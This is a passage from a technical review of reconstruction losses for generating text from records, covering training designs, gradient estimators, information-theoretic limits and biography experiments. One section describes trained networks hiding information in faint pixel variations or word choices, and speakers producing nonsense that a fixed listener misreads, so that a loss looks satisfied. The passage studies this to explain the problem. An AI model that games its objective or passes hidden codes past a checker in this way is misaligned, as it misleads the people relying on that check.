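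where $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ is the human translation, $s$ is the sequence of hidden states, $R$ is the reconstructor's probability and $\lambda = 1$. In a check of 200 Chinese sentences, the share of source words left untranslated fell from 18.2% to 16.2%, and the share translated too often fell from 3.9% to 2.4%.

The reconstructor can also help choose a translation after training. The translator proposes several candidates, and the system picks the one with the best combined score for probability and reconstruction. With ten candidates, training with the reconstructor raised BLEU from 30.7 to 31.2, and also using it to choose among candidates raised BLEU to 31.7. This choice requires no gradient, so the discrete words cause no difficulty.

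### Designs for records

To generate text from records, Wiseman and colleagues adapted the reconstructor, Chisholm and colleagues added a reader that shares weights with the generator, and Qader and colleagues passed an approximate gradient through the generated words. *CycleGT* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2020) and *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (Wang, Collins and colleagues, 2023) alternate between training the generator and training the reader. Reinforcement learning is another option.

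| Design | What the reader predicts | What the reader gets | What the record-recovery loss trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman and colleagues | a few entries of the record | decoder states computed from the human text | generator and reader |
| Chisholm and colleagues | the whole record | generated text | reader, and the weights it shares with the generator |
| Qader and colleagues | the whole record | generated text | generator and reader, with an approximate gradient |
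| Guo and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | the whole record | generated text | reader only |
| Reinforcement learning | the whole record | several generated texts | generator, and sometimes the reader |

### Predicting entries from the decoder's states

Wiseman and colleagues train their generator with teacher forcing, so its decoder computes the hidden states from the human summary. They split the sequence of states into blocks of at most 100. From each block $b$, a small network makes three predictions. Each prediction $p_k$ gives probabilities for the entity, the type and the value, and their product is the probability of an entry such as (Tyler Johnson, points, 27).

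The loss for one block is

$$L(b) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \min_{r \in x} \left[-\log p_k(r \mid b)\right]$$

where $r$ ranges over the entries in the box score. For each prediction, the minimum selects the entry that already has the highest probability, and training raises that probability further.

The formula printed in the paper has the minus sign outside the minimum, so it selects the least probable entry instead of the most probable. If three entries have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the version above selects the first and gives a loss of 0.7, while the printed version selects the last and gives 4.6. Training with the printed version would raise the probability of the least likely of 628 entries. According to the paper's text, the loss should make the most probable record more probable, so the printed sign is almost certainly a mistake.

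An average summary of 337 words has four blocks with three predictions each, or 12 predictions for the 628 entries in the box score. The loss therefore does not require the whole box score to be recoverable, which suits a selective summary. The predictions can also repeat an entry. The researchers found it helpful to penalize differences between a block's three predictions, which pushes them towards the same entry. They suggest this may help when a block contains enough information for fewer than three entries.

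The gradient is exact in this design because computing the loss doesn't involve choosing words. It passes from the reader through the hidden states to the decoder, the attention mechanism and the encoder, but it doesn't reach the final layer, which turns a hidden state into word probabilities. The decoder can therefore lower the loss by storing information about the record in its hidden states without becoming more likely to include it in the text.

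Later work on translation suggests that this is a real problem. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that reconstruction from hidden states "can be too easy" and that its loss quickly became insignificant. The researchers instead reconstructed the source from actual translations, to keep the model from reserving part of its hidden states for memorizing the input. This approach follows *Bi-Directional Differentiable Input Reconstruction for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2018), which used a single model for both translation directions.

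Wiseman and colleagues also point out that one of their copy mechanisms works like a reconstruction loss for single words. If the human text contains "27" and the mechanism copies it, training teaches the decoder to select the entry the number came from. This loss acts directly on the decoder's word selection.

### Sharing weights with the reader

Chisholm and colleagues compute the reconstruction loss from generated text. For each training pair, the generator writes a biography by greedy decoding, and a second encoder-decoder turns the biography back into a string of slots and values. Training minimizes the sum of the ordinary next-word loss and this reconstruction loss.

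The gradient of the record-text-record loss stops at the generated words, as the paper acknowledges. The loss can therefore affect the generator only through the weights the two networks share. These probably include the word embeddings, which the generator already uses for both input and output.

Suppose the generator's sentence about the squash player Mathias Tuomi leaves out his country. The reader still has to predict "finland". The gradient changes the reader's weights to make "finland" more probable given this text, perhaps because "tuomi" looks like a Finnish name. The gradient contains no information about how a different text would have affected the loss. Any benefit to the generator, such as a better vector for "finland", is a side effect of learning a related task with the same weights.

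The side effect may still be large, since the biographies improved considerably in BLEU and human preference. But this design does not directly penalize text that is hard to turn back into its record, even though its loss formula appears to.

### Passing a gradient through discrete words

Qader and colleagues wanted the reconstruction losses to train both models, and they combined four losses:

$$L = w_1 L_{\text{gen}} + w_2 L_{\text{read}} + w_3 L_{\text{TRT}} + w_4 L_{\text{RTR}}$$

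$L_{\text{gen}}$ trains only the model that predicts the text from the record, and $L_{\text{read}}$ trains only the model that predicts the record from the text. Both are ordinary losses on matched pairs. The two cycle losses use unmatched records and texts, and their gradients go through both models. For the restaurant data, the researchers kept 10,000 pairs matched and split another 32,000 into separate sets of records and texts. For the company corpus, they kept the 10,500 pairs whose records and texts were most similar and split the other 24,500.

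The best weights were 0.1 for the two losses for predicting records and 1 for the other two. The researchers gave the record losses less weight because the reader learned faster than the generator and would otherwise have overfitted. The loss for recovering the record from generated text therefore had a tenth of the weight of the loss for recovering human text, so much of what the generator learned from the cycles was how to reproduce human sentences.

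To pass a gradient from the reader to the generator, they used the *straight-through* method. By the chain rule, the gradient for the generator's weights is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{RTR}}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L_{\text{RTR}}}{\partial \hat{y}_t} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{y}_t}{\partial p_t} \cdot \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $p_t$ is the list of word probabilities at position $t$, and $\hat{y}_t$ is the chosen word, written as a list with a 1 for that word and a 0 for every other word. The chain rule multiplies the three factors, although the paper prints plus signs between them. The middle factor is zero because a small change in the probabilities doesn't change the chosen word.

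The straight-through method computes the loss from the actual word but treats the middle factor as 1 when it computes the gradient. The first factor gives a slope for every word in the vocabulary, the rate at which the reader's loss would change if its input contained slightly more of that word's vector. If the text contains "Smith", the slope for "Gorlitz" should be negative, because adding a little of that name's vector would help the reader recover the founder. The method passes these slopes to the probabilities as if no word had been chosen, so training makes "Gorlitz" more probable.

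Qader and colleagues used a refinement from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each word's probability $\pi_i$ and turns the results into a new list of weights:

$$z_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}, \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

Each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the *temperature* $\tau$ is a setting. Noise of this form makes the word with the largest weight a random sample from the generator's probabilities. The reader gets that single word, while the gradient is computed from the smooth weights.

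Suppose "Smith", "Gorlitz" and "Duncan" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.2, 0.9 and −0.3. At a temperature of 1, which the researchers used, the weights are 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10. The reader therefore gets "Gorlitz", but the gradient is computed as if the input were a mixture of all three names. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights are 0.13, 0.87 and almost 0, which is much closer to a single word.

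This method gives a biased gradient, meaning that it is wrong on average, not just noisy. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) explains that the bias arises because the gradient belongs to a different computation from the one that produced the output.

An invented example with the simplest version, which has no added noise, shows how badly this can go. Suppose the generator can write only "Gorlitz" or "Smith", and the reader's loss is 0.1 for "Gorlitz" and 2.3 for "Smith". Making "Gorlitz" more probable lowers the average loss at a rate of 2.2 per unit of probability. The straight-through method never compares these two losses. It uses only the slope at the chosen word, and the loss may follow a curve between the two names. Let $z$ be the share of "Gorlitz" in a mixture of the two vectors, and suppose the loss is

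$$f(z) = 2.3 + z - 3.2z^2$$

This gives the right losses at both ends, but the slope is +1 at "Smith" and −5.4 at "Gorlitz". If the generator gives "Gorlitz" a probability of 0.1, the average slope is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5.4) = +0.36$. Training would therefore make the correct name less probable.

Newer methods reduce the bias but can make the gradients vary more from sample to sample. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes one that in effect averages the slopes at both ends. Here that gives $(1 - 5.4)/2 = -2.2$, which is exactly right, though it would only be approximate for a more complicated curve. In the paper's test on a small image model, the method's gradients had a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for the straight-through method. Lowering the temperature in the version with added noise also reduces bias and increases variation. According to an analysis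 in *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), some bias can remain even as the temperature approaches zero.

Biased gradients often work well in practice, and Qader and colleagues cite several successful uses. The method changes the generator's parameters according to how well the reader can recover the record, as the record-text-record loss seems meant to do. But the gradient is approximate, and in this case the loss has a small weight.

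### Training one model at a time

Guo et al. and Wang et al. let the gradient stop at the generated words. They freeze one model, use it to produce synthetic training pairs, and train the other on those pairs. Then they swap roles. This procedure, called *iterative back-translation*, also comes from machine translation.

In the record-text-record cycle, the frozen generator writes a text for each record, and the reader learns to predict the record from the text. In the text-record-text cycle, the frozen reader extracts a record from each human-written text, and the generator learns to write the text from the extracted record. The record-text-record loss therefore never changes the generator. (One sentence in the paper by Wang and colleagues says that the text-record-text cycle trains the text-to-data model, but a later sentence correctly names the data-to-text model.)

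The generator can still improve, because a better reader extracts better records for the generator's training pairs. The texts in these pairs are always human-written, so the generator never learns to imitate machine-written sentences, although the reader's errors can corrupt its input records.

This arrangement can reduce the mismatch between records and reference texts or reproduce it. If the reader extracts every fact in a sentence, the resulting pair has no unsupported facts, so it may be cleaner than the original infobox and its article. But if the reader misses a fact, training teaches the generator to state something that its input does not contain.

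The reader in *CycleGT* takes the names and values in the text, which come either with the data or from an existing extraction program, and classifies the relation between each pair, with "no relation" as one option. It therefore cannot output a value that is missing from the text. Wang and colleagues use the language model T5 for both directions, so their reader writes the triples as a string and can generate a value that is not in the text.

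Guo and colleagues use no matched pairs and instead assume that the texts and records cover the same kind of content. Wang and colleagues also tested training without pairs, but in their main low-resource setting they first trained both models on 100 pairs. They swapped the roles after each pass through the data, for up to 50 passes.

*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure to train Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions. One copy of the model wrote answers to questions, and the other wrote questions for answers. After training, the researchers compared each original question or answer with its reconstruction and discarded the 5% of pairs that matched worst. Developers could filter synthetic record-text pairs the same way, much as Tu and colleagues used reconstruction to choose among translations.

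### One record through a training step

Guo and colleagues give an example record with two triples: (Allen Forest, genre, hip hop) and (Allen Forest, birth year, 1981). The following steps use Wang and colleagues' T5 set-up, with invented outputs and probabilities.

1. The program joins the triples into one string, with tags to mark each subject, predicate and object, and puts "Generate in English:" in front.
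2. The frozen generator writes "Allen Forest is a hip hop musician from Chicago." It has omitted the birth year and added a city.
3. The reader gets this sentence after the prompt "Extract Triples:", and its target is the original record. If each part of the record counts as one token, the reader might assign these probabilities:

| Part of the record | Probability | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
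| Allen Forest | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| genre | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| hip hop | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Allen Forest | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| birth year | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 1981 | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average loss is 0.85. If the sentence had included the birth year, the last two probabilities might have been 0.90 and 0.95, and the average loss 0.07. The omission therefore raises the loss, but the update changes only the reader, which becomes more likely to output 1981 for a sentence that does not contain it. Unless other training changes the generator, it will write the same sentence the next time it gets this record.

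"Chicago" does not appear in the table because the target record has no triple about a city. The reader gets no reward for extracting the city and may learn to ignore places in similar sentences.

The roles then switch. Suppose the separate collection of texts includes the sentence "Allen Forest, a hip hop musician, was born in 1981."

4. The frozen reader extracts a record from this sentence.
5. The generator gets the extracted record, and its target is the human-written sentence. The update makes that sentence more probable.

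If the reader extracts both triples, the generator learns to include a birth year when the record contains one. This could correct the omission in step 2, although the record-text-record loss would not contribute directly to the correction. If the reader extracts only the genre, the generator learns to write "was born in 1981" for a record with no birth year.

The two cycles can also reinforce an error. A generator that often adds cities produces training examples that teach the reader to ignore cities. The reader may then leave cities out of the records it extracts from human texts, and those pairs teach the generator to add more cities. The papers do not measure how often this happens. Starting with accurate pairs should make this error less likely, because the reader learns early that a city in the text belongs in the record.

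### Rewarding the generator for recovery

Reinforcement learning can train the generator directly, without a gradient through the words. The generator samples a text $\hat{y}$, and the reader's score becomes a reward:

$$r(\hat{y}) = \log p_\phi(x \mid \hat{y})$$

The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(\hat{y})\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x) \right]$$

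where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts sampled from the generator. The formula requires only the value of the reward and the generator's own probabilities, so it does not matter that the words are discrete. It is the basis of the method known as REINFORCE, and Xia and colleagues used it to train the model that translates into the other language. The model that translates back has an ordinary gradient, so they trained both at once.

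The REINFORCE gradient is correct on average, unlike the straight-through gradient, but individual samples are very noisy. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) calls the variance "prohibitively high", especially in networks with other sources of randomness. In an experiment by Jang and colleagues, a network with 20 discrete choices predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. The test loss was 73.1 with REINFORCE and 59.7 with their straight-through method, so a biased gradient can train a better model than an unbiased one. A sentence also involves about 20 choices, but each has thousands of options. Xia and colleagues used the two best translations from a beam search instead of random samples, so their gradient is not guaranteed to be correct on average.

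More recent systems reduce the noise by comparing several texts for the same input. *Think Twice* (2025) describes one such method, GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each text's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. It then applies the resulting number, called the *advantage*, to every token in that text.

Suppose the generator writes four texts about Allen Forest. Two include the birth year and get a reward of −0.4, and two leave it out and get −5.1. These rewards are sums of the log-probabilities from the earlier example. Their average is −2.75 and their standard deviation is 2.35, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then makes the two texts with the birth year more probable, so it penalizes omissions directly, which alternating training does not do. If one of the texts with the birth year also says "from Chicago", that phrase gets the same +1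 as "1981".

A text can make its record easy to recover without being good prose. "Allen Forest hip hop 1981", for example, would probably get a high reward. Xia and colleagues addressed this with their reward for natural language, though it was only 0.5% of the total weight. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should have a similar effect.

*Towards Unsupervised Language Understanding and Generation by Joint Dual Learning* (2020) applied such rewards to generating text from records. It distinguishes rewards for the text in the middle of the cycle, which train the generator, from rewards for the record at the end, which train the reader. A system can therefore reward recovery of the record without improving the generator if it applies the reward only to the reader's output.

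Researchers have since used similar rewards for other tasks. *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) trains an image generator partly by captioning its images and comparing the captions with the original prompts. *Kongzi* (2025), a language model for history, learns from a reward that compares a graph of facts extracted from its answer with one extracted from the correct answer.

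*Kongzi* illustrates an advantage of reinforcement learning, although its reward is not the probability of recovering an input. A reward can be any number a program can compute, so it need not have a gradient. Qader and colleagues gave this as a reason to replace their straight-through method in future work. For records, a developer could have the reader extract triples from the generated text and subtract points for each triple that is not in the record. That would penalize "from Chicago" directly, provided the reader extracts the city.

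## What recovering the record can and cannot rule out

The case for training with a reconstruction loss is a short argument:

1. A text that departs from the record makes the record harder to recover.
2. Training lowers the recovery error.
3. Therefore, training makes departures from the record rarer.

Chisholm and colleagues wanted their generator "to only express those facts present in the data". They write that, ideally, a perfect fact extractor would compare the facts in the output with those in the input. They had no such extractor, so they added a reader and required the text to be "predictive of the input facts". The reader's loss restricts what the text may leave out or change, whereas their original aim was to restrict what it may add.

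Whether the second premise holds depends on the design. If the loss trains only the reader, the recovery error can fall while the generator keeps writing the same text. Even if the loss trains the generator, the first premise is false for many additions.

### London, Leeds and an invented founder

Suppose a company's record gives its headquarters as London and has no founder slot. A reader gets one of three texts and has to predict the headquarters:

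| Text | Content | Probability of "London" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | based in London | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | based in Leeds | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| C | based in London, founded by John Smith | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The reconstruction loss heavily penalizes the contradiction in B but not the addition in C. It therefore does not counteract the ordinary next-word loss, which may favour naming a founder because so many human-written texts do.

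Contradictions and omissions can also add little to the loss. If a text gives the city as London in one sentence and Leeds in the next, the reader might assign each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of only 0.69. An omission adds little if the reader can guess the missing value. In the Wikidata biographies, the value of the gender slot almost never appears in the human-written sentence, but the reader can usually infer it from the first name.

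### When an addition has a cost

Many readers generate the record as a sequence, so they also have to predict where it ends. The record in the example ends after "London". If text C makes the reader assign a higher probability to a founder slot coming next, the reader might give the end a probability of only 0.3, which adds 1.20 to the loss. Text C then has a higher loss than A, though still a much lower loss than B.

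A reader can also predict a value for every slot a record could have. Tseng, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Generative Model for Joint Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, use a separate classifier for each slot in the restaurant data, with "not_mention" as one of the possible values. If there were a founder slot like this, the correct answer for the London company would be "not_mention", and text C would make that answer less probable.

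Either approach works only if the added fact fits the *schema*, the set of slots the reader can output. In *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Wang (2020) examined 30 human-written basketball summaries and classified 157 pieces of content that the box score did not support. About 44% concerned history, such as career highs and recent form, and 21% concerned the teams' schedules. A reader that outputs only box-score entries cannot represent either kind, so a generator could invent them without penalty.

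The loss also works only if the reader has not learned to ignore such statements. The reader would learn a probability of 0.3 for the end of the record if 30% of the training texts that name a founder came with a record that had no founder slot. If that share were 90%, the reader would learn a probability of 0.9, and the invented founder would add only 0.11 to the loss. The penalty weakens as more training texts state facts missing from their records, so the loss offers the least protection on data where additions are most common.

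Research on relation extraction, the task of finding triples in text, suggests that this effect is large. The DocRED dataset pairs Wikipedia passages of about 200 words with triples that annotators chose from candidates from Wikidata and an extraction model. In *Revisiting DocRED* (2022), Tan, Xu and colleagues had annotators check many more candidates, which raised the average from 12.5 to 28.1 triples per passage. One passage said that Max Martin and Shellback produced a Taylor Swift song, but the original triples listed only Martin.

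In *Class-Adaptive Self-Training for Relation Extraction with Incompletely Annotated Training Data* (2023), Tan, Xu and colleagues trained an extractor on the original triples and tested it on the fuller set. Of the triples it extracted, 88.4% were correct, but it found only 28.9% of those in the fuller set. A reader with similarly low recall would miss most additions, even those that fit its schema.

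In an experiment from the 2022 paper, researchers took a cleaner dataset of single sentences and relabelled 30% of the related pairs of names as unrelated. The model's F1 score barely changed (from 96.8 to 96.5) when it only had to say how two related names were connected, but fell from 90.9 to 68.5 when it also had to decide whether they were related at all. Part of this drop is artificial, because the researchers also altered the test labels, which made some correct answers count as wrong. Still, incomplete records seem to do little harm to the skill needed to penalize "Leeds" and much more to the one needed to penalize John Smith.

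### Counting what is extra

Some older systems compare the text and the record in both directions. Dušek and Jurčíček (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings*, trained a classifier to predict which of the slot-value combinations in the training data a text expresses. The penalty is the number of combinations that appear in the text or the record but not both. Text A would get a penalty of 0, and B would get 2, because London is missing and Leeds is extra. Text C would get 1, but only if "founder: John Smith" occurs in the training data. Otherwise the classifier has no output for that combination, and the penalty is 0.

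The system uses this penalty to choose among candidate texts after training. In a hand check of 42 sentences about restaurants, it reduced errors of meaning from 32 to 19. The restaurant data suits the method because its input vocabulary had only about 45 symbols, with placeholders for names. Checking the names of company founders would require a list of tens of thousands of names, and an invented name might still be missing from it. *Stochastic Language Generation in Dialogue using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) similarly subtracts 100 points from a candidate's score for each missing or redundant slot.

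Shen, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation*, also choose among candidates, but they score each one by how well a separately trained reader recovers the attributes in the input:

$$\text{score}(y) = p_\phi(x \mid y)^{0.4} \cdot p_\theta(y \mid x)^{0.6}$$

Here $x$ is the record, $y$ is a candidate text, and $p_\phi$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities from the reader and the generator. For a coffee shop called Fitzbillies, the generator alone left out the food, the price range and the customer rating. The text with the best combined score included all three. The score does not measure whether the text mentions attributes that the record lacks, and the paper leaves the balance between saying too little and saying too much to future work.

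### What the loss measures

Information theory makes the limitation precise. Let $X$ be a random record and $Y$ the text that the generator writes for it. The average reconstruction loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_\phi(X \mid Y)] = H(X \mid Y) + \mathbb{E}_Y\left[\text{KL}\left(p(X \mid Y)\,\|\,p_\phi(X \mid Y)\right)\right] \geq H(X \mid Y)$$

The *conditional entropy* $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the record that remains once the text is known. The KL term measures how far the reader's probabilities are from the best possible ones. It is never negative, so the average loss is an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty.

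Suppose records differ only in the headquarters, which is equally likely to be in any of eight cities. If the text never gives the city, the remaining uncertainty is $\ln 8 = 2.08$. If it always gives the right city, the uncertainty is 0. An average loss of 0.1 would therefore guarantee that the text leaves very little about the record undetermined. But if the generator gives the right city and then adds a founder chosen at random, the uncertainty is still 0, so the bound does not limit what the text adds.

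The reverse quantity, $H(Y \mid X)$, is the uncertainty about the text once the record is known. Inventing a founder's name at random raises it, but so does varying the wording between "based in" and "headquartered in". An invented name does not raise it if the generator always produces the same name for the same record.

No quantity of this kind can measure whether the record supports a statement. Suppose half the records list London and half list Leeds. One generator always names the right city, and another always names the wrong one. In both cases, the record can be recovered perfectly from the text, and the probabilities are the same apart from swapped labels. Entropies depend only on the probabilities, not on what "London" means, so they are also the same, even though the records support all of the first generator's statements and contradict all of the second's.

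An addition can even lower the loss. Suppose two records differ only in the founding year, 1962 in one and 1971 in the other, and the text leaves out the year. The reader can only guess between the two, for a loss of 0.69. If the generator invents the founder John Smith for the first record and Mary Jones for the second, a reader that has learned this pattern can recover the year from the name, with a loss near 0. The loss falls although the text still omits the year and now also includes an invented founder.

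A fuller version of the objective would discourage this. Tseng and colleagues derive their losses on unmatched data from a lower bound on the probability of the data. Without the hidden variable that their model also uses, the bound for a record $x$ is

$$\log p(x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}\left[\log p_\phi(x \mid \hat{y})\right] - \text{KL}\left(p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)\,\|\,p(\hat{y})\right)$$

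The first term is the reconstruction loss with its sign reversed. The second compares the generator's texts with the probability $p(\hat{y})$ of such texts in general. If the generator always writes the same text for a given record, the second term equals $-\log p(\hat{y})$, so an extra phrase usually increases the penalty. The penalty would now apply to an invented founder, but also to a supported fact.

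Tseng and colleagues leave this kind of term out of their training objective. For unmatched texts, they say they make no assumptions about which records are likely, and their loss for unmatched records has no term that compares the generated text with ordinary text. In early work on translation, the reward for natural language was a partial substitute for such a term.

### Codes between the generator and the reader

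A generator that always swaps London and Leeds would get a high loss from a reader trained on human-written text. But a reader trained alongside the generator can learn the swap, and the loss then falls to almost zero. It can also learn less obvious codes.

The best-known case involves CycleGAN, an image system that trains one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the recovered photographs contained details that weren't visible in the maps. One original photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed plain grey there, but the recovered photograph had the dots in the right places.

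The first network had stored the missing detail in tiny variations in the map's pixels. Random noise of about 3 levels out of 256, too faint to see, ruined the recovery, and so did saving the map as a JPEG. The second network helped make this encoding work. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make it produce a chosen photograph.

CycleGAN also penalizes maps that look unrealistic, but this did not prevent the hidden code because the variations that carried it were invisible. Chu and colleagues attribute the problem to maps containing less information than photographs. Many photographs correspond to the same map, so a map without hidden code is not enough to recover its photograph. A short summary likewise contains less information than a record with hundreds of entries. The more entries a good summary should leave out, the more a generator can reduce its reconstruction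 loss by hiding them in the text.

A text generator could encode information in its choice of words. For example, it might write "based in" for companies founded before 1970 and "headquartered in" for newer ones. Every statement would be supported, but the reader could recover something about the founding year from a text that never mentions it. If the reader can use such a code, a low loss is no longer good evidence even that the text covers the record.

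Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, observed this in a game where a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one. When both networks learned only from success in the game, the listener was right 98% of the time on difficult pairs, but people who read the same messages were right only 50%, which is chance.

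In another version, the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the speaker chose captions, the listener was right 88% of the time and people were right 92% of the time. When training also changed how both networks processed the pictures, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one.

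A fixed reader cannot learn a code, but a generator can still exploit its mistakes. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, trained speakers with a fixed listener in a similar game with three pictures of coloured shapes. With a vocabulary of 15 words, the speaker succeeded 99% of the time with that listener and 80% with a listener it had not trained with. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 word pieces, it succeeded 98% of the time with the first listener and 37% with the second, when chance is 33%. Only 1% of the word pieces in the large-vocabulary speaker's messages appear in normal descriptions of the shapes.

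The speaker had produced nonsense that this particular listener interpreted with high confidence. Averaging the predictions of 30 separately trained listeners largely closed the gap, probably because their predictions differed on unfamiliar messages. The share of normal word pieces rose to 48%.

These experiments suggest training the reader only on human-written texts, freezing it, and checking the results with a second reader. Limiting how far the generator can move from ordinary prose also helps. When Lazaridou and colleagues used a fixed listener, a speaker free to change its wording succeeded 80% of the time with the listener and 68% with people. A speaker that could only choose among captions from a frozen model scored 88% with the listener and 87% with people, though another of this type had a larger gap (93% and 86%).

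Altering the output before the reader gets it might also disrupt a code. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) tried flipping, rotating and recolouring images between the two networks, but the model still hid information. Random noise helped somewhat, but the images lacked detail. The natural equivalent for text is paraphrasing, which should remove a code that relies on the choice between "based in" and "headquartered in". But a good paraphrase would keep an invented founder's name, along with any information it carries.

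### Good texts leave things out

Rebuffel and colleagues raise a different objection, that a reconstruction loss assumes a one-to-one match between the record and the text, even though a writer is supposed to select what to include. They describe earlier results with these losses on selective data such as WikiBio as "only marginally efficient".

The loss allows many texts for the same record, as long as each text identifies the record, so "one-to-one" is slightly too strong. It penalizes using the same text for two different records, but selecting which facts to include often requires this. For example, if the records of two squash players differ only in place of birth, and a one-sentence biography does not need to give the place, the sentence should be the same for both.

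Human-written biographies are highly selective. Chisholm and colleagues counted how often each slot's value appears word for word in the sentence:

| Slot | Share of sentences that contain the value |
|---|---|
| Name | 98% |
| Date of birth | 88% |
| Occupation | 67% |
| Citizenship | 52% |
| Place of birth | 25% |
| Place of death | 17% |
| Gender | 0% |

The method misses paraphrases, such as "Finnish" for Finland, so the true shares are higher. Even so, most of the human-written sentences seem to leave out the place of birth, while a loss for reconstructing the whole record would push a generator to include it in nearly every sentence.

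The loss also weights facts by how hard they are to guess, regardless of their importance. If a reader must guess among 30,000 equally likely birth dates, omitting the date adds 10.3 nats to the loss. Omitting an occupation that the reader can narrow down to five equally likely options adds 1.6 nats, even if the occupation is the reason the person has an article. For a box score, omitting a reserve player's exact minutes could add more to the loss than omitting the name of the winning team, which the reader might guess from the rest of the summary.

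The objection is much weaker for WebNLG and the restaurant data, where the text should state every fact. For texts that should state only some of the facts, one answer is to recover only those facts.

Wang does this for basketball. The system first selects a list of box-score entries to write about. During training, for each number in the text, a small network has to identify the matching cell among the selected entries. The network gets the row and column names but not the values, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct cell. If the text gives Dwight Howard 26 points, the network should choose the cell for Howard's points, not the one for his rebounds. The loss covers only the selected entries, so it does not penalize the text for omitting the others.

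This answers the objection about selection, but the loss still doesn't penalize additions. A number with no matching cell has no correct answer, so it adds nothing to the loss, and neither does a claim without a number. In outputs for 30 games, the share of sentences with wrong claims fell from 11.8% to 8.9% with the new loss, and repetition fell from 9.2% to 3.7%. The share of ungrounded sentences went from 3.1% to 3.3%, or seven or eight sentences in each case. The sample is small, but this is the pattern we would expect from the London example.

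### What the opposite cycle penalizes

Another reply is to use the text-record-text cycle, whose records ideally contain only what a human writer chose to include. The loss then doesn't reward the generator for mentioning facts the writer left out. But if every training record contains only facts to be stated, the generator gets no practice in leaving facts out, and it may try to state everything in a full infobox.

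This cycle never checks generated text against the record the generator was given. Its average loss is an upper bound on $H(Y \mid \hat{X})$, the uncertainty about the human-written text $Y$ that remains once the extracted record $\hat{X}$ is known. The loss appears to address additions because it is high when, for example, $Y$ names a founder and $\hat{X}$ does not, which makes the name hard to predict.

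Suppose the human-written text is "Founded by Ann Reed, the company is based in London", and the reader extracts only the headquarters. If the loss trains only the generator, the generator learns to add a founder that isn't in the record, which is the kind of error the loss was supposed to prevent. The same problem arises with Allen Forest's missing birth year. In the design of Qader and colleagues, the loss also trains the reader, making it more likely to extract the founder. With this more complete record, the generator can learn to name a founder only when the record has one.

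Even an improved reader cannot record the founder's name correctly if the schema has no founder slot. If the reader and generator train together, the reader could put "Ann Reed" in the product slot, and the generator could learn to turn that entry back into a founder. The loss would be low even though the intermediate record was wrong.

Even a perfect record would not bring this loss to zero. Tseng and colleagues note that many texts can express the same record, though each text should correspond to only one record. "Founded by Ann Reed" and "Ann Reed founded the company" support the same triple, but the generator has to predict the exact words the human writer used. Much of the loss therefore measures differences in wording, and a generator can lower it by imitating the style of the human-written texts without becoming more faithful to the record.

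## What experiments on records found

The London and Leeds example suggests that training with a reconstruction loss should reduce contradictions and omissions but do little about additions. Most of the published experiments fit this prediction. In one, additions also fell sharply, though probably for a different reason. None of the experiments tests the prediction conclusively, because the generators usually differ in more than the loss and most studies count only some kinds of error.

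### Biographies

Chisholm and colleagues compared a plain encoder-decoder with one that shared its weights with a reader. Adding the reader raised BLEU from 33.1 to 41.0. Crowd workers compared sentences about 82 people, two at a time. They preferred the sentence from the generator with the reader to the plain generator's for 77% of the people, and to a template's for 62%. They preferred the human-written sentence to the one from the generator with the reader for 60%, which was not a significant difference.

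Neither BLEU nor a choice between two sentences measures support in the record, so the researchers also checked the sentences for 50 people by hand:

| Text | Precision against the record | Coverage | Facts per sentence | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.74 | 5.1 | 21.2 |
| Plain generator | 0.96 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 19.7 |
| Generator with reader | 0.93 | 0.62 | 5.2 | 19.1 |
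| Human-written | 0.81 | 0.61 | 6.1 | 23.7 |

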